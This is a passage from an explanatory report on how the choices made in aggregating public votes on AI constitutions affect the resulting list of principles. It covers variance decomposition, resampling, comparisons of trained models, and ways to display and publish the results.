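If there is no gap in scores at the cut-off, organisers can collect more votes on the statements near it. A second round in which all participants voted on 20 borderline statements would take each person a few minutes and reduce the standard error from about 0.05 to 0.02. No votes on those statements would then be missing, so the method of handling missing votes would no longer affect their scores directly. The choice between overall agreement, bridging and proportional representation would still affect which of the 20 made the list.

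## How can one tell which choices drive the variation?

When the list of principles changes between specifications, organisers need to know which choices are responsible so that they can justify those choices, study them further or put them to participants. Before dividing up the variation, an analyst has to choose which outcome to record under each specification, because a choice that matters for one outcome may not matter for another. The selected statements are the easiest outcome to record, either as inclusion shares or as the overlap between lists, but a developer may care more about how a model trained on each list would behave.

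### Do different principles produce different models?

Huang and colleagues trained two models with the same data, number of training steps and random seeds, changing only the constitution. One model used the 75 public principles and the other used Anthropic's existing constitution. The team counted roughly 50% overlap in concepts between the two documents, so switching constitutions was probably a bigger change than most alternative specifications of a single vote would produce.

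| Test | Public constitution | Existing constitution |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (language understanding), % correct | 72.3 | 72.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics), % correct | 85.6 | 85.2 |
| Helpfulness, Elo score | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, Elo score | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

Elo scores summarise which model's answers human raters preferred. On the usual scale, a lead of 22 points means winning about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call the last score "harmfulness" in their table and "harmlessness" in their text, so it isn't entirely clear which model did better, but the difference is small either way.

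Other tests showed more differences between the two models. The public model was less biased on all nine dimensions of a test for social stereotypes. Its answers to opinion-poll questions were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every American political group, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the scientific consensus, while the other model refused to answer. That explanation fits the public constitution's emphasis on objectivity. An analyst who looked only at the four scores in the table would have concluded that the constitution hardly mattered.

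With only one model trained on each constitution, we can't tell how much of the difference between them is due to chance. Lower bias on nine dimensions is weaker evidence than nine independent results would be, because a model's nine scores may rise and fall together, much as the hurricane estimates did. Training several models on the same constitution with different random seeds would show how much the scores vary when the constitution stays the same. Using the same seeds for both models makes the comparison more controlled but doesn't measure that variation.

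*C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect that small changes to a list of principles will have little effect on safety. It used a statistical method to find clusters of related principles and kept 15 of the 58 in an existing constitution, an overlap of 0.26 between the two versions. A model trained on the short version still did well on safety tests and kept its ability to reason and do mathematics. The paper also cites Kundu and colleagues, who found that a few general principles produce a relatively harmless assistant but that specific ones give finer control over its behavior. A broad safety score is therefore a poor test of whether a specific rule made any difference.

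A principle's wording may matter more than whether it sits a few places higher or lower on the list. The models that Kyrychenko and colleagues trained followed negatively framed principles well but struggled with positively framed ones. Over half of the public principles in Collective Constitutional AI encourage good behavior, while the existing constitution focuses more on discouraging bad behavior.

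The reasons given for a rule can also matter. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about a Model Spec before the usual fine-tuning on example answers. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which Spec the documents discussed. One experiment concerned preferences among cheeses, which one of the two Specs explained in terms of affordability. Huang and colleagues did not train their models this way. But if a developer wants to add public principles to a document that includes reasons for its principles, as Anthropic's current constitution does, the analysis should include the choice of who writes those reasons.

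### Comparing constitutions without retraining

Training a model for each of several hundred specifications would take far too much compute. Giving one model different principles and comparing its judgements takes much less. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) compares 339 constitutions on a single benchmark, all with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Longer constitutions tended to score higher, so an analyst who compares lists of different lengths may partly be measuring length. The model without a constitution was given a differently worded, more ambiguous question, so its score isn't directly comparable with the rest.

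A single total score can also hide the effect of the constitution. *MedConstBench* (2026) tests ten models under four constitutions on problems in medical ethics. Scores for beneficence, the duty to act for the patient's good, started high and barely changed, while scores for autonomy and justice changed the most. The effect also depended on the model.

An analyst should record how often two constitutions favor the same answer, as well as how accurate each one is. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* describes two constitutions that different language models extracted from the same human preferences. They predicted people's choices in new conversations about equally well (65.7% and 66.0%), but their content differed substantially. They may also have favored different answers. Each was wrong in about 34% of cases, so they would disagree in 68% of cases if they were never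 wrong about the same one.

This could take fairly little computation for public input. Kyrychenko and colleagues had a small language model apply 185 principles, one at a time, to 1,800 conversations, making 333,000 judgements. An analyst could do the same once for each statement in a public vote, then calculate, for each specification, which answer most of its selected statements favor. If two lists of statements favor the same answer in 98% of conversations, choosing between them makes little practical difference, provided that the conversations include cases where the disputed statements apply. Conversations about cooking, for example, won't show the effect of a rule on medical advice.

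The shortcut of having a language model apply the principles directly can mislead, especially about wording. Positively framed principles matched human preferences better when applied this way, but trained models struggled to follow them. It therefore makes sense to also train models on a few of the lists of principles that disagree most, with several random seeds for each.

### An invented grid of eight specifications

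The same arithmetic can divide the variation in any of these outcomes. In this invented example, the outcome is the number of statements that pass a fixed cut-off. The analysis varies three choices, each with two options: strict or lenient moderation, two or three opinion groups, and the product or geometric mean of the groups' agreement rates. The cut-off is 0.723 for the product and 0.850, the square root of 0.723, for the geometric mean.

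| Groups | Rule | Strict moderation | Lenient moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Product | 100 | 110 |
| Three | Product | 60 | 70 |
| Two | Geometric mean | 100 | 110 |
| Three | Geometric mean | 96 | 106 |

Changing one choice at a time can miss effects that depend on another choice. Suppose the organisers used strict moderation, two groups and the product, then varied each choice separately. Lenient moderation adds 10 statements, a third group removes 40, and the geometric mean changes nothing, because the two cut-offs are equivalent with two groups. The organisers would conclude that the choice between the product and the geometric mean doesn't matter, but with three groups, switching to the geometric mean raises the number of statements from 60 to 96.

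Across all eight specifications, the average number of statements kept is 94, and the variance (the average squared distance from 94) is 308. To find how much each choice contributes, the analyst compares the averages for its two options. Specifications with two groups keep 105 statements on average and those with three keep 83. Each average is 11 away from 94, so grouping contributes 11² = 121 of the 308.

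| Source of variation | Average under each option | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation | 89 strict, 99 lenient | 5² = 25 | 8% |
| Grouping | 105 with two groups, 83 with three | 11² = 121 | 39% |
| Rule | 85 for the product, 103 for the geometric mean | 9² = 81 | 26% |
| Grouping and rule in combination | | 308 − 25 − 121 − 81 = 81 | 26% |

The shares add up to 99% because of rounding. The last row is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one choice depends on another. Here the interaction is entirely between grouping and rule, because lenient moderation adds 10 statements regardless of the organisers' other choices.

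### Eta-squared and Sobol indices

The first three shares are values of eta-squared (η²), the fraction of the variance that comes from differences between the options' averages. In a complete grid where every specification counts equally, eta-squared is the same as the first-order Sobol index, a measure from sensitivity analysis, which studies how the inputs of a calculation affect its result. There is also a total Sobol index, which includes interactions:

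$$S_i=\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(E[Y\mid X_i]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)},\qquad T_i=\frac{E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

*Y* is the result, *Xᵢ* is choice *i*, and *X*₍∼ᵢ₎ is all the other choices. The first-order index *S* is the fraction of the variance that would disappear, on average, if everyone made choice *i* the same way. The total index *T* is the fraction that would remain, on average, if everyone made all the other choices the same way.

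For the rule, the remaining variance is 0 with two groups and 18² = 324 with three. The average is 162, so the total index is 162/308, or 53%. The total index is 66% for grouping and 8% for moderation. The three indices add up to more than 100% because those for grouping and the rule both include the interaction between these two choices. Organisers can use the total index to judge whether a choice is safe to ignore, since a choice with a first-order index of zero may still matter in combination with others.

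*One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2023) shows how large interactions can be in practice. Simson and colleagues trained models to predict which Americans have public health insurance, varying nine design decisions to give 61,440 combinations. For each combination, they measured how unequal the model's error rates were across racial groups, and the results covered the whole range from 0 (equal) to 1 (completely unequal).

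How the researchers split the data into training and test sets accounted for 37.5% of the variance. The cut-off that turns the model's scores into yes-or-no predictions accounted for only 8.1% by itself, but its interaction with the split accounted for another 31.3%. For example, a 10% cut-off produced the least fair models under one way of splitting the data and the fairest, on average, under all the others.

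Simson and colleagues then left each model unchanged and varied only the evaluation, for example by testing on a single city or by combining all minorities into one group. They evaluated each model in 28 ways, and for 94.5% of the models the highest and lowest scores were at least 0.9 apart. Similarly, when researchers judge constitutions by the behavior of trained models, the choice of test could matter more than the choice of constitution.

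### From counts to lists and rankings

Two specifications could each select 100 statements and have few in common, so counting the selected statements doesn't show which ones were selected. If the organisers fix the length of the list, the count doesn't vary. The analyst can instead record a 1 for each statement that a specification selects and a 0 for each that it leaves out. A statement with inclusion share *p* then has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), which the analyst can divide among the choices in the same way.

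Suppose that one statement in the invented grid makes the list except when the organisers combine three groups with the product rule. It appears in six of the eight specifications, so its inclusion share is 0.75 and its variance is 0.1875. Grouping, rule and their interaction each account for a third. Adding up such contributions across all statements gives shares for the list as a whole. The total also has a simple meaning:

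$$D=2\sum_s p_s(1-p_s)$$

*D* is the average number of statements on which two specifications, drawn at random with replacement, disagree. If 80 statements make the list under every specification and 40 make it under half of them, two random specifications will disagree on 20 statements on average.

Rankings are another possible outcome, and researchers who build composite indicators have long studied them. A composite indicator combines several measurements into one score, often to rank countries. Its designers must choose which measurements to include, how to put them on a common scale and how to weight them. Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola (2005), in *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis techniques as tools for the quality assessment*, proposed studying the effect of these choices while the indicator is being built, because critics often doubted that the resulting rankings were robust.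 Organisers of a public vote could likewise run the analysis on pilot votes, while they can still change the procedure.

### Why the shares depend on the alternatives

A choice point's share of the variance depends partly on the effects of the other choice points in the grid. Suppose lenient moderation in the invented example added 40 statements instead of 10. Moderation's share would rise from 8% to 59%, and grouping's would fall from 39% to 18%, even though grouping would still change the average by 22 statements. An analyst should therefore report the size of each effect in statements as well as its share.

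Near-duplicate options can change which choice accounts for the most variance. If the analyst adds a second version of the geometric mean that selects exactly the same statements, the grid grows from eight specifications to 12. The rule then accounts for 31% of the variance and grouping for 27%, which reverses their order even though the added specifications produce no new list of statements. Removing redundant specifications prevents this, but the results still depend on whether the analyst chooses mild or extreme alternatives.

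Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025), in *Estimating the extent and sources of model uncertainty in political science*, found that the choice of countries and years and the definition of the outcome mattered more than the choice of control variables. They analysed four topics, including the generosity of welfare states, and ranked the choices using three methods, with consistent results. Auspurg's objection to mixing different questions applies here too. If the relationship between an economic factor and welfare spending really differs between groups of countries, part of the variation attributed to the choice of countries reflects that difference rather than uncertainty about method.

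The most important choice can also differ by topic. In *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, Crainic, Yee and Koh studied language models that stand in for survey respondents. They varied the language model, its persona, the framing of the question, the tone of the instructions, the randomness of the output and the number of examples in the prompt. The full grid had 2,592 cells across six language models, and they used 600 specifications on three questions from a 2024 American election survey. On gun control, the framing of the question had an eta-squared of 0.160, compared with 0.065 for the language model. On the other two questions, the language model mattered most.

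Even if each of the other five choices had explained as much as the language model did on gun control, all six together would have explained less than half of the variance (0.160 + 5 × 0.065 = 0.485). Interactions and randomness in the models' answers probably account for much of the rest. Still, the difference between simulated Democrats and Republicans went in the expected direction in 95%, 95% and 83% of cases on the three questions, so a result can keep its direction even when its size varies a lot. An organiser who uses language models to merge statements or predict missing votes should calculate each choice's share of the variance separately for topics such as privacy and political neutrality, because an average across topics might not be accurate for any of them.

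The direction of a result isn't always stable. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) reports a specification curve of 2,430 configurations for anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number mentioned beforehand. The effect was negative, absent or stronger than in typical studies of people, depending on the language model, prompt, question and other settings.

### Sampling from a large grid

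A small random sample of specifications is enough to find the main causes of variation, but not to rank the minor ones. Simson and colleagues repeated their calculation on random samples of their 61,440 results. The shares of variation from a 1% sample, about 614 combinations, had an average correlation of 0.996 with those from the full grid. This figure mostly reflects the few choices with large effects. The rank correlation, which gives the minor choices equal weight, was 0.53 with a 1% sample and reached 0.94 with a 20% sample.

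The number of specifications matters more than the percentage. One percent of the 450 specifications suggested for the Collective Constitutional AI votes would be four or five, which is far too few. A small sample can mislead even if it is carefully balanced. Consider these four specifications from the invented grid:

| Moderation | Groups | Rule | Statements kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Two | Product | 100 |
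| Strict | Three | Geometric mean | 96 |
| Lenient | Two | Geometric mean | 110 |
| Lenient | Three | Product | 70 |

Lenient moderation actually adds ten statements, but in these four results it appears to remove eight, because strict moderation averages 98 statements and lenient moderation averages 90. The interaction between grouping and rule distorts the comparison even though every option appears twice, and these four results alone give no way to detect the distortion.

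One method Ganslmeier and Vlandas used is easy to adapt to lists. They drew a specification at random, changed one choice, and recorded whether the sign or statistical significance of the estimate changed. They repeated this 50,000 times. For lists, the analyst could instead count how many statements enter or leave after each change. In the invented grid, the average change would be 22 statements for grouping, 18 for the rule and 10 for moderation. This method still changes one choice at a time, but it starts from many specifications, so it would not miss the effect of the rule.

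The averages don't show which combinations of choices cause the variation. Ganslmeier and Vlandas, in *Assessing the degree and drivers of sensitivity in political science*, stress that a result's stability depends on the combination of decisions. Miao and colleagues likewise found that no single choice fully separated the positive from the negative results in their 4,392 specifications on immigration and welfare. After finding the choices with the largest effects, an analyst should therefore tabulate the results for every combination of those choices.

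### Is the variation larger than sampling noise?

A change in a statement's score means little if a new sample of participants would have changed it just as much. Suppose that two opinion groups each cast 70 votes on a statement, about as many in total as a typical statement received in Collective Constitutional AI, and that 86% of each group would agree with it. The standard error of each group's agreement rate is

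$$\sqrt{\frac{0.86\times0.14}{70}}\approx0.041,$$

and the standard error of the product is approximately

$$\sqrt{2}\times0.86\times0.041\approx0.05.$$

Without the added 1 and 2, the expected score is 0.86² = 0.74. With them, each group's estimate falls to about 0.85 and the score to about 0.72, almost exactly the cut-off Huang and colleagues used. The statement would make the list in about half of all samples, even if the organisers never changed their procedure. A shift of 0.01 from another way of filling in missing votes would be small compared with this sampling noise. A third group with the same level of agreement would lower the score by about 0.1, or twice the standard error.

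An analyst can compare the two kinds of variation by resampling participants within every specification:

1. Draw 1,002 participants at random, with replacement, from the original 1,002. Keep each person's votes together.
2. Run every specification on this new table, including the steps that fill in missing votes and form the groups.
3. Record which statements each specification selects.
4. Repeat the procedure a few hundred times with new draws.

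All specifications should use the same draw in each round, so that differences between them don't come from having different participants. Running 450 specifications on 500 draws each would take 225,000 runs. If that takes too long, 60 randomly chosen specifications with 200 draws each would need 12,000.

The two statements in this invented example have the same inclusion share but need different remedies:

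| Statement | Selected with two groups | Selected with three groups | Average | Variance from grouping | Variance from sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The chatbot should avoid slang." | 90% of draws | 20% of draws | 55% | 0.1225 | 0.1250 |
| "The chatbot should admit mistakes." | 60% of draws | 50% of draws | 55% | 0.0025 | 0.2450 |

Grouping causes about half of the variation for the statement about slang, so the organisers need a good reason for the number of groups they chose. Grouping causes only 1% of the variation for the statement about mistakes, so there the organisers would do better to collect more votes.

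Simson and colleagues ran a simpler check of this kind by repeating their whole analysis with five random seeds, each of which split the data differently. The shares were very similar. For public votes, the analyst can calculate the shares separately for each draw of participants. If grouping ranks first in 480 of 500 draws, the finding probably doesn't depend on who happened to take part. If grouping and the rule often swap ranks, the analyst shouldn't claim that either matters more.

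Resampling can make the opinion groups look more compact than they are, because someone drawn three times becomes three participants with identical votes. To check for this, the analyst can draw a random half of the participants without replacement. For a simple average, results from random halves vary about as much as results from new full-size samples would. But each statement in a half-sample has half as many votes, so the added 1 and 2 have more influence on its score.

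Neither method simulates a completely new vote. A different 1,002 people would also have submitted different rules, so resampling the stored votes tends to underestimate how much the list would change if the organisers ran the process again.

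## How should the results be displayed and read?

A specification curve of overlap scores shows how much the list of principles changes but not which statements enter or leave it. An analyst can therefore add a grid that shows every list in full and a table that sorts the statements by how often they appear. The three displays are easiest to compare on one small, invented vote.

### Three displays of one vote

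Participants voted on eight rules for a chatbot, and the organisers' list has room for four. One opinion group contains 80% of the participants and the other 20%. The scores leave out the added 1 and 2.

| The chatbot should… | Overall agreement | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|
| say when it is unsure | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| tell the truth | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| never lie | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| decline to give medical advice | 0.88 | 0.49 |
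| be good | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| refer users to a human expert | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| give both sides of political issues | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| address users formally | 0.39 | 0.14 |

The analyst varies three choices, giving eight specifications: whether the ranking uses overall agreement or group-aware consensus, whether to merge "never lie" into "tell the truth" before selecting, and whether moderation is strict, which removes "be good" as too vague, or lenient, which keeps it. The organisers published the list from group-aware consensus, merged duplicates and strict moderation.

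**A curve of overlap.** The horizontal axis has one position for each specification, and the vertical axis is the Jaccard overlap with the published list, from 0 to 1. The analyst draws one dot per specification, sorted from most to least overlap, and marks the options used in a panel underneath:

| | 1 (published) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Overlap** | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
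| Group-aware consensus | ■ | ■ | ■ | | ■ | | | |
| Overall agreement | | | | ■ | | ■ | ■ | ■ |
| Duplicates merged | ■ | ■ | | ■ | | ■ | | |
| Duplicates separate | | | ■ | | ■ | | ■ | ■ |
| Strict moderation | ■ | | ■ | ■ | | | ■ | |
| Lenient moderation | | ■ | | | ■ | ■ | | ■ |

Changing any one choice replaces one of the four statements, and changing two or three replaces two. An overlap of 0.60 sounds worse than "three of the four statements stay", so the axis should also show the number of shared statements. The published list is the least typical of the eight. Its average overlap with the other seven is 0.45, while the others' averages range from 0.52 to 0.58. The plot can make it look central because it is always at 1.00.

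**A grid shows each statement as a row and each specification as a column.** The columns keep the same order, and the rows run from highest to lowest inclusion share. A dot means the specification selects the statement, and a dash means the statement was available but scored too low. M means the analyst merged the statement into another, and R means a moderator removed it.

| The chatbot should… | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Selected |
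|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| say when it is unsure | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | 8 of 8 |
| tell the truth | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | 8 of 8 |
| refer users to a human expert | ● | ● | ● | ● | – | – | – | – | 4 of 8 |
| never lie | M | M | ● | M | ● | M | ● | ● | 4 of 8 |
| decline to give medical advice | – | – | – | ● | – | ● | ● | ● | 4 of 8 |
| be good | R | ● | R | R | ● | ● | R | – | 3 of 8 |
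| give both sides of political issues | ● | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | 1 of 8 |
| address users formally | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | 0 of 8 |

Without the letters, a blank cell would look like a public rejection. "Be good" is missing from five lists, but it lost the vote in only one of them. "Never lie" is missing from four lists that all contain the same idea in other words.

**A table of always, sometimes and never.** To fill in the last column, the analyst compares how often a statement appears under each option of a choice. The medical rule appears on all four lists that use overall agreement and on none of the four that use group-aware consensus, so the choice between the two moves it. In this example, a choice counts as moving a statement if it changes the share of lists that include the statement by at least 75 percentage points.

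| Category | The chatbot should… | Published? | What moves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | say when it is unsure | Yes | |
| Always | tell the truth | Yes | |
| Sometimes | decline to give medical advice | No | Aggregation rule |
| Sometimes | never lie | Merged | Merging; the idea stays on the list |
| Sometimes | be good | No | Moderation |
| Sometimes | refer users to a human expert | Yes | No single choice; changing any two removes it |
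| Sometimes | give both sides of political issues | Yes | Any one change removes it |
| Never | address users formally | No | |

Most readers should probably see this table first. It shows that half of the published list depends on procedure, and that the rule about politics is there only because the organisers chose one combination. The grid is more useful for checking the table. For the 450 specifications and 275 statements suggested for Collective Constitutional AI, it would have 123,750 cells. An analyst could leave out the statements that always or never appear and print the rest with the columns grouped by aggregation rule.

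### What interactive tools offer

On a screen, readers can rearrange the results. *Boba* (Liu, Kale and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool that draws one dot for each analysis and a diagram of the decisions behind them, with the most influential decisions in darker blue. Clicking on a decision splits the dots by option. Readers can also select a range of results, such as all the negative estimates, and see which options are unusually common among them. In the invented vote, selecting every list that contains the medical rule would raise the share using overall agreement from 50% to 100%.

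Liu and colleagues tested Boba by comparing code and by reanalysing two published examples themselves, so their evaluation doesn't show how well other readers understand the displays. The mortgage lending example does show the value of looking past the summary, because the estimates formed three peaks that came from two decisions about control variables. But the uncertainty around individual estimates was so wide that the peaks overlapped heavily, and the models predicted a continuous number when the real outcome was a category.

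Boba is mainly for the person who built the analysis. *Milliways* (Sarma, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) is a tool for readers who may disagree with that person. It shows one row per specification, next to the code and the data, and lets readers exclude any option they consider unjustified. For example, a reader of the invented vote who thinks "be good" was too vague could exclude lenient moderation. The rule about human experts would then appear under three of the four remaining specifications, instead of four of the original eight.

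Sarma and colleagues tested Milliways with five researchers who already knew multiverse analysis, and report that participants could use it for the usual tasks, such as finding which decisions affect a result. Testing with five experienced users can reveal problems with a design, but it gives little evidence of how a member of the public would cope with the tool.

### What happens when people see several results

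*Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on less experienced readers. Its 48 participants knew some statistics but not enough to build a multiverse analysis. Each considered two questions, whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs and whether group size affects which capuchin monkeys win a fight. For one question, participants saw a single analysis, always the one with the highest or lowest result of the nine available. For the other, they saw a specification curve with either three or all nine analyses. They gave their best guess and a range of plausible values before and after seeing the analyses for each question.

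The researchers measured how far people moved from their first guess towards an extreme result, where 0 means not at all and 1 means all the way. This figure was 0.28 lower, on average, when people saw several analyses. Their final guesses were also closer to the median of the nine. There was less clear evidence that seeing the disagreement made people less sure. Their ranges of plausible values widened by only about 2% of the scale, and the data leave some doubt about whether they widened at all.

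The curve also took more work to read. Participants spent 138 seconds longer on it and, on a nine-point scale, rated the material 0.67 points more complex and its presentation 0.41 points more demanding. The comparison between three analyses and nine was too imprecise to show which is better. Two thirds of participants still preferred the display with alternatives. Without that display, people rarely thought of alternatives, and only six named a specific control variable or model when asked what they would try next.

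The participants read the curve in different ways. Seven described widening their uncertainty, five relied on the median, four looked for the one correct analysis, and one picked the analysis that best matched their own beliefs. The sample came from one university and the researchers' networks, and the researchers departed from their preregistered plan by removing some extreme values. They also chose the single analysis to be extreme, so a more typical one would presumably have misled people less.

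No published study seems to have tested how people read a grid of selected statements. Readers would have no median to rely on, and many would probably treat the published list as the correct answer and the rest as deviations from it. Showing three complete lists first might help: the published one, the one that differs most from it, and one in between.

*Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a language model to lay out the decisions behind possible answers to an open question as a tree that people can explore. Fifteen students tested it, five each in philosophy, poetry and AI alignment. The alignment group, all graduate students in computer science, worked on difficult requests from OpenAI's CoVal data, such as one for help with cheating on an exam. Each student ranked four answers and wrote how an assistant should respond and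 why. They then spent about 35 minutes marking paths through the tree as ideal, acceptable or unacceptable, and revised what they had written.

All five students made changes. One replaced their ideal answer, one added a second ideal answer, two kept a refusal but added a reason or an offer of help, and one added three considerations. One student traced a set of bad answers to a single earlier assumption and asked to reject everything below it at once. Confidence rose for three students and fell for two, one of whom explained that "the fact that I've gotten more clarity makes me less confident." This group's trees were large, averaging 173 decisions and 394 answers. In the other groups, a philosophy student called the tree "overwhelming" and a poetry student felt "cluttered".

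Everyone used the tree second, so some of the revisions may reflect more time to think. The study also looked at individual opinions, not the results of a vote. Still, it suggests that people can use a map of decisions to work out what they think, and that organisers shouldn't judge a display by whether it makes readers more confident.

### An inclusion share is not a probability

"Refer users to a human expert" appears in four of the eight lists. It would be a mistake to read this as a 50% chance that the public wants it, because the analyst chose the specifications. That reading would be valid only if they had been drawn at random from a known set and each were equally likely to be right. Rohrer and colleagues report that earlier researchers called this mistake the "illusion of probability". They add that the specifications depend on one another, which can make agreement between them look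 more impressive than it is.

They also describe the alternative of treating every result from a justified specification as possible and ignoring how often it occurs. This is logically safer but hard to use, because in a grid of 450 specifications, a statement selected 449 times would fall into the same "sometimes" category as one selected once. It seems sensible to give the count, as in "449 of 450", rather than a percentage, and to name the one specification that leaves the statement out.

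Sampling error is different because a frequency can reasonably describe chance in that case. Sarma and colleagues criticise Boba for combining the two kinds of uncertainty in one shape. Milliways instead shows the upper and lower bounds across specifications. In the earlier resampling example, these bounds would be far apart for the rule about slang and close together for the rule about admitting mistakes, although the two rules have the same average.

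### Two ways to misuse the spread

A large grid of specifications can hide a strong reason for one choice. Sarma and colleagues illustrate this with simulated data on social media use and depression. Their analysis has 192 specifications, and half of them control for physical activity. In this example, a reader with the right expertise would recognise that activity is a collider, a variable that both social media use and depression affect. Controlling for it distorts the relationship between them, so those 96 results deserve no weight.

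Organisers can have an equally strong reason to prefer one option, such as a promise before the vote that no small group would be outvoted. Readers can't see that promise in a display that gives all eight columns equal prominence, so each option should come with a sentence explaining why it is included and whether the organisers had committed to it.

The other misuse is to treat a wide spread as proof that the public has no stable views. A developer that dislikes the published list could point to the four specifications with an overlap of 0.33 and go back to writing the rules itself. But the participants' votes are the same in all eight columns. Only the organisers' choices differ, and two rules appear in every column. The fair comparison is between the public list and whatever would replace it. A document written by the developer's staff also depends on who took part and how they settled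 disagreements, and leaving those choices unexamined doesn't make the document more stable.

### Hullman's doubts and three replies

In a February 2026 blog post, *What a multiverse good for anyway?*, Jessica Hullman asks what readers would gain if an AI agent could produce a multiverse analysis of any paper at almost no cost. She thinks this is already nearly true. Hullman, a co-author of Rohrer and colleagues' paper, describes three uses for such an analysis: prompting reflection and criticism, persuading readers that a finding is solid, and reaching a conclusion. Rohrer used one to persuade, in a study showing that under the vast majority of specifications, birth order made no significant difference to almost any of the personality traits examined.

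Hullman is most comfortable with the first use. To draw conclusions from a grid, people have to agree on what belongs in it, and she sees no reason to expect that to be easier than agreeing on a single analysis. She warns against using the method as "a data-driven way to defer hard decisions". A commenter on the post went further and argued that researchers should state the assumptions of one analysis more clearly instead of running many.

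Her warning applies well to public input, because choosing between majority rule and protection for small groups is that kind of decision. Three replies are possible, and some work better than others.

One option is to weight the specifications by quality. Boba can do this by giving more weight to models that better predict held-back data. That could help analysts compare methods for filling in missing votes, but they can't use held-back data to determine whether a majority rule is better than a bridging rule. Organisers would have to choose the weights for those rules themselves. If they gave overall agreement a weight of 70%, the medical rule in the example would have a weighted share of exactly 70%, so the calculation would only repeat their judgement.

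Reporting each aim separately works better. The result for the medical rule would then be clear, since it is on every list under one aim and on none under the other. The rule about human experts is on three of the four group-aware lists, so whether it is included there still depends on merging and moderation.

Organisers can also name a main specification in advance and present the rest as context. Rohrer and colleagues suggest something similar for research papers, with one main analysis in the text and the multiverse in a supplement. Naming a main specification gives readers a clear answer and respects any promise made to participants. Authors may leave out the supplement when it doesn't support them, so organisers should also promise before the vote to publish the full grid. Organisers can name a main specification and still report by aim. Doing both answers most of Hullman's concern,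 because somebody has openly made the hard decision before anyone calculates the spread.

### What each reader needs

To decide which rules to adopt and where more work would help, a developer needs the always-sometimes-never table, with each statement's score and distance from the cut-off. In the invented example, the developer could adopt the two stable rules, ask participants which aim they prefer before deciding on medical advice, and look for a clearer version of "be good".

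A participant mostly wants to know what happened to a particular statement. The organisers could provide a short history of each one, such as "You proposed that the chatbot should never lie. We merged this with a similar rule, which is on the final list." Someone whose statement was removed needs to know why and, if enough people voted on it before that, how they voted.

An outside critic needs to be able to disagree with the grid, and that takes more than a finished chart. Milliways asks for a results file listing the options behind every specification, along with the code and the data, and an analyst can export the display as a single web page to publish with a report. For public input, the organisers should publish the following:

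| Material | What to include | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | Every agree, disagree and pass, in order, under anonymous participant numbers; votes on removed statements | Repeat the grouping and the count, and try looser moderation |
| Statement history | Original wording, whether an organiser or a participant wrote it, later edits and merges | Delete the seeds, or merge the statements differently |
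| Moderation log | Time, decision and reason for each statement, including those nobody voted on | Check whether moderators applied their criteria consistently |
| Code | Software version, settings, and the models and prompts for any step that used AI | Reproduce the published list before changing anything |
| Random seeds and groups | Starting values and each participant's group at every update | Recover the groups behind the published scores |
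| Specifications | Every option tried or rejected, with reasons, and every failed run | Add a missing alternative or exclude a weak one |

Organisers who use Polis need to save the group assignments during the vote, because its exports keep only the last update.

Publishing all this creates a privacy risk. A person's votes on 38 statements are distinctive, and a friend who knows a few of that person's opinions might recognise their record and learn how they voted on the rest. Organisers can reduce the risk by publishing the order of the votes without exact times and by keeping demographic answers in a separate file that nobody can link to individual votes. Statements that reveal something about their author may need rewording or removal before release, and the moderation log should record those changes too. Participants should know before they vote what the organisers will publish.
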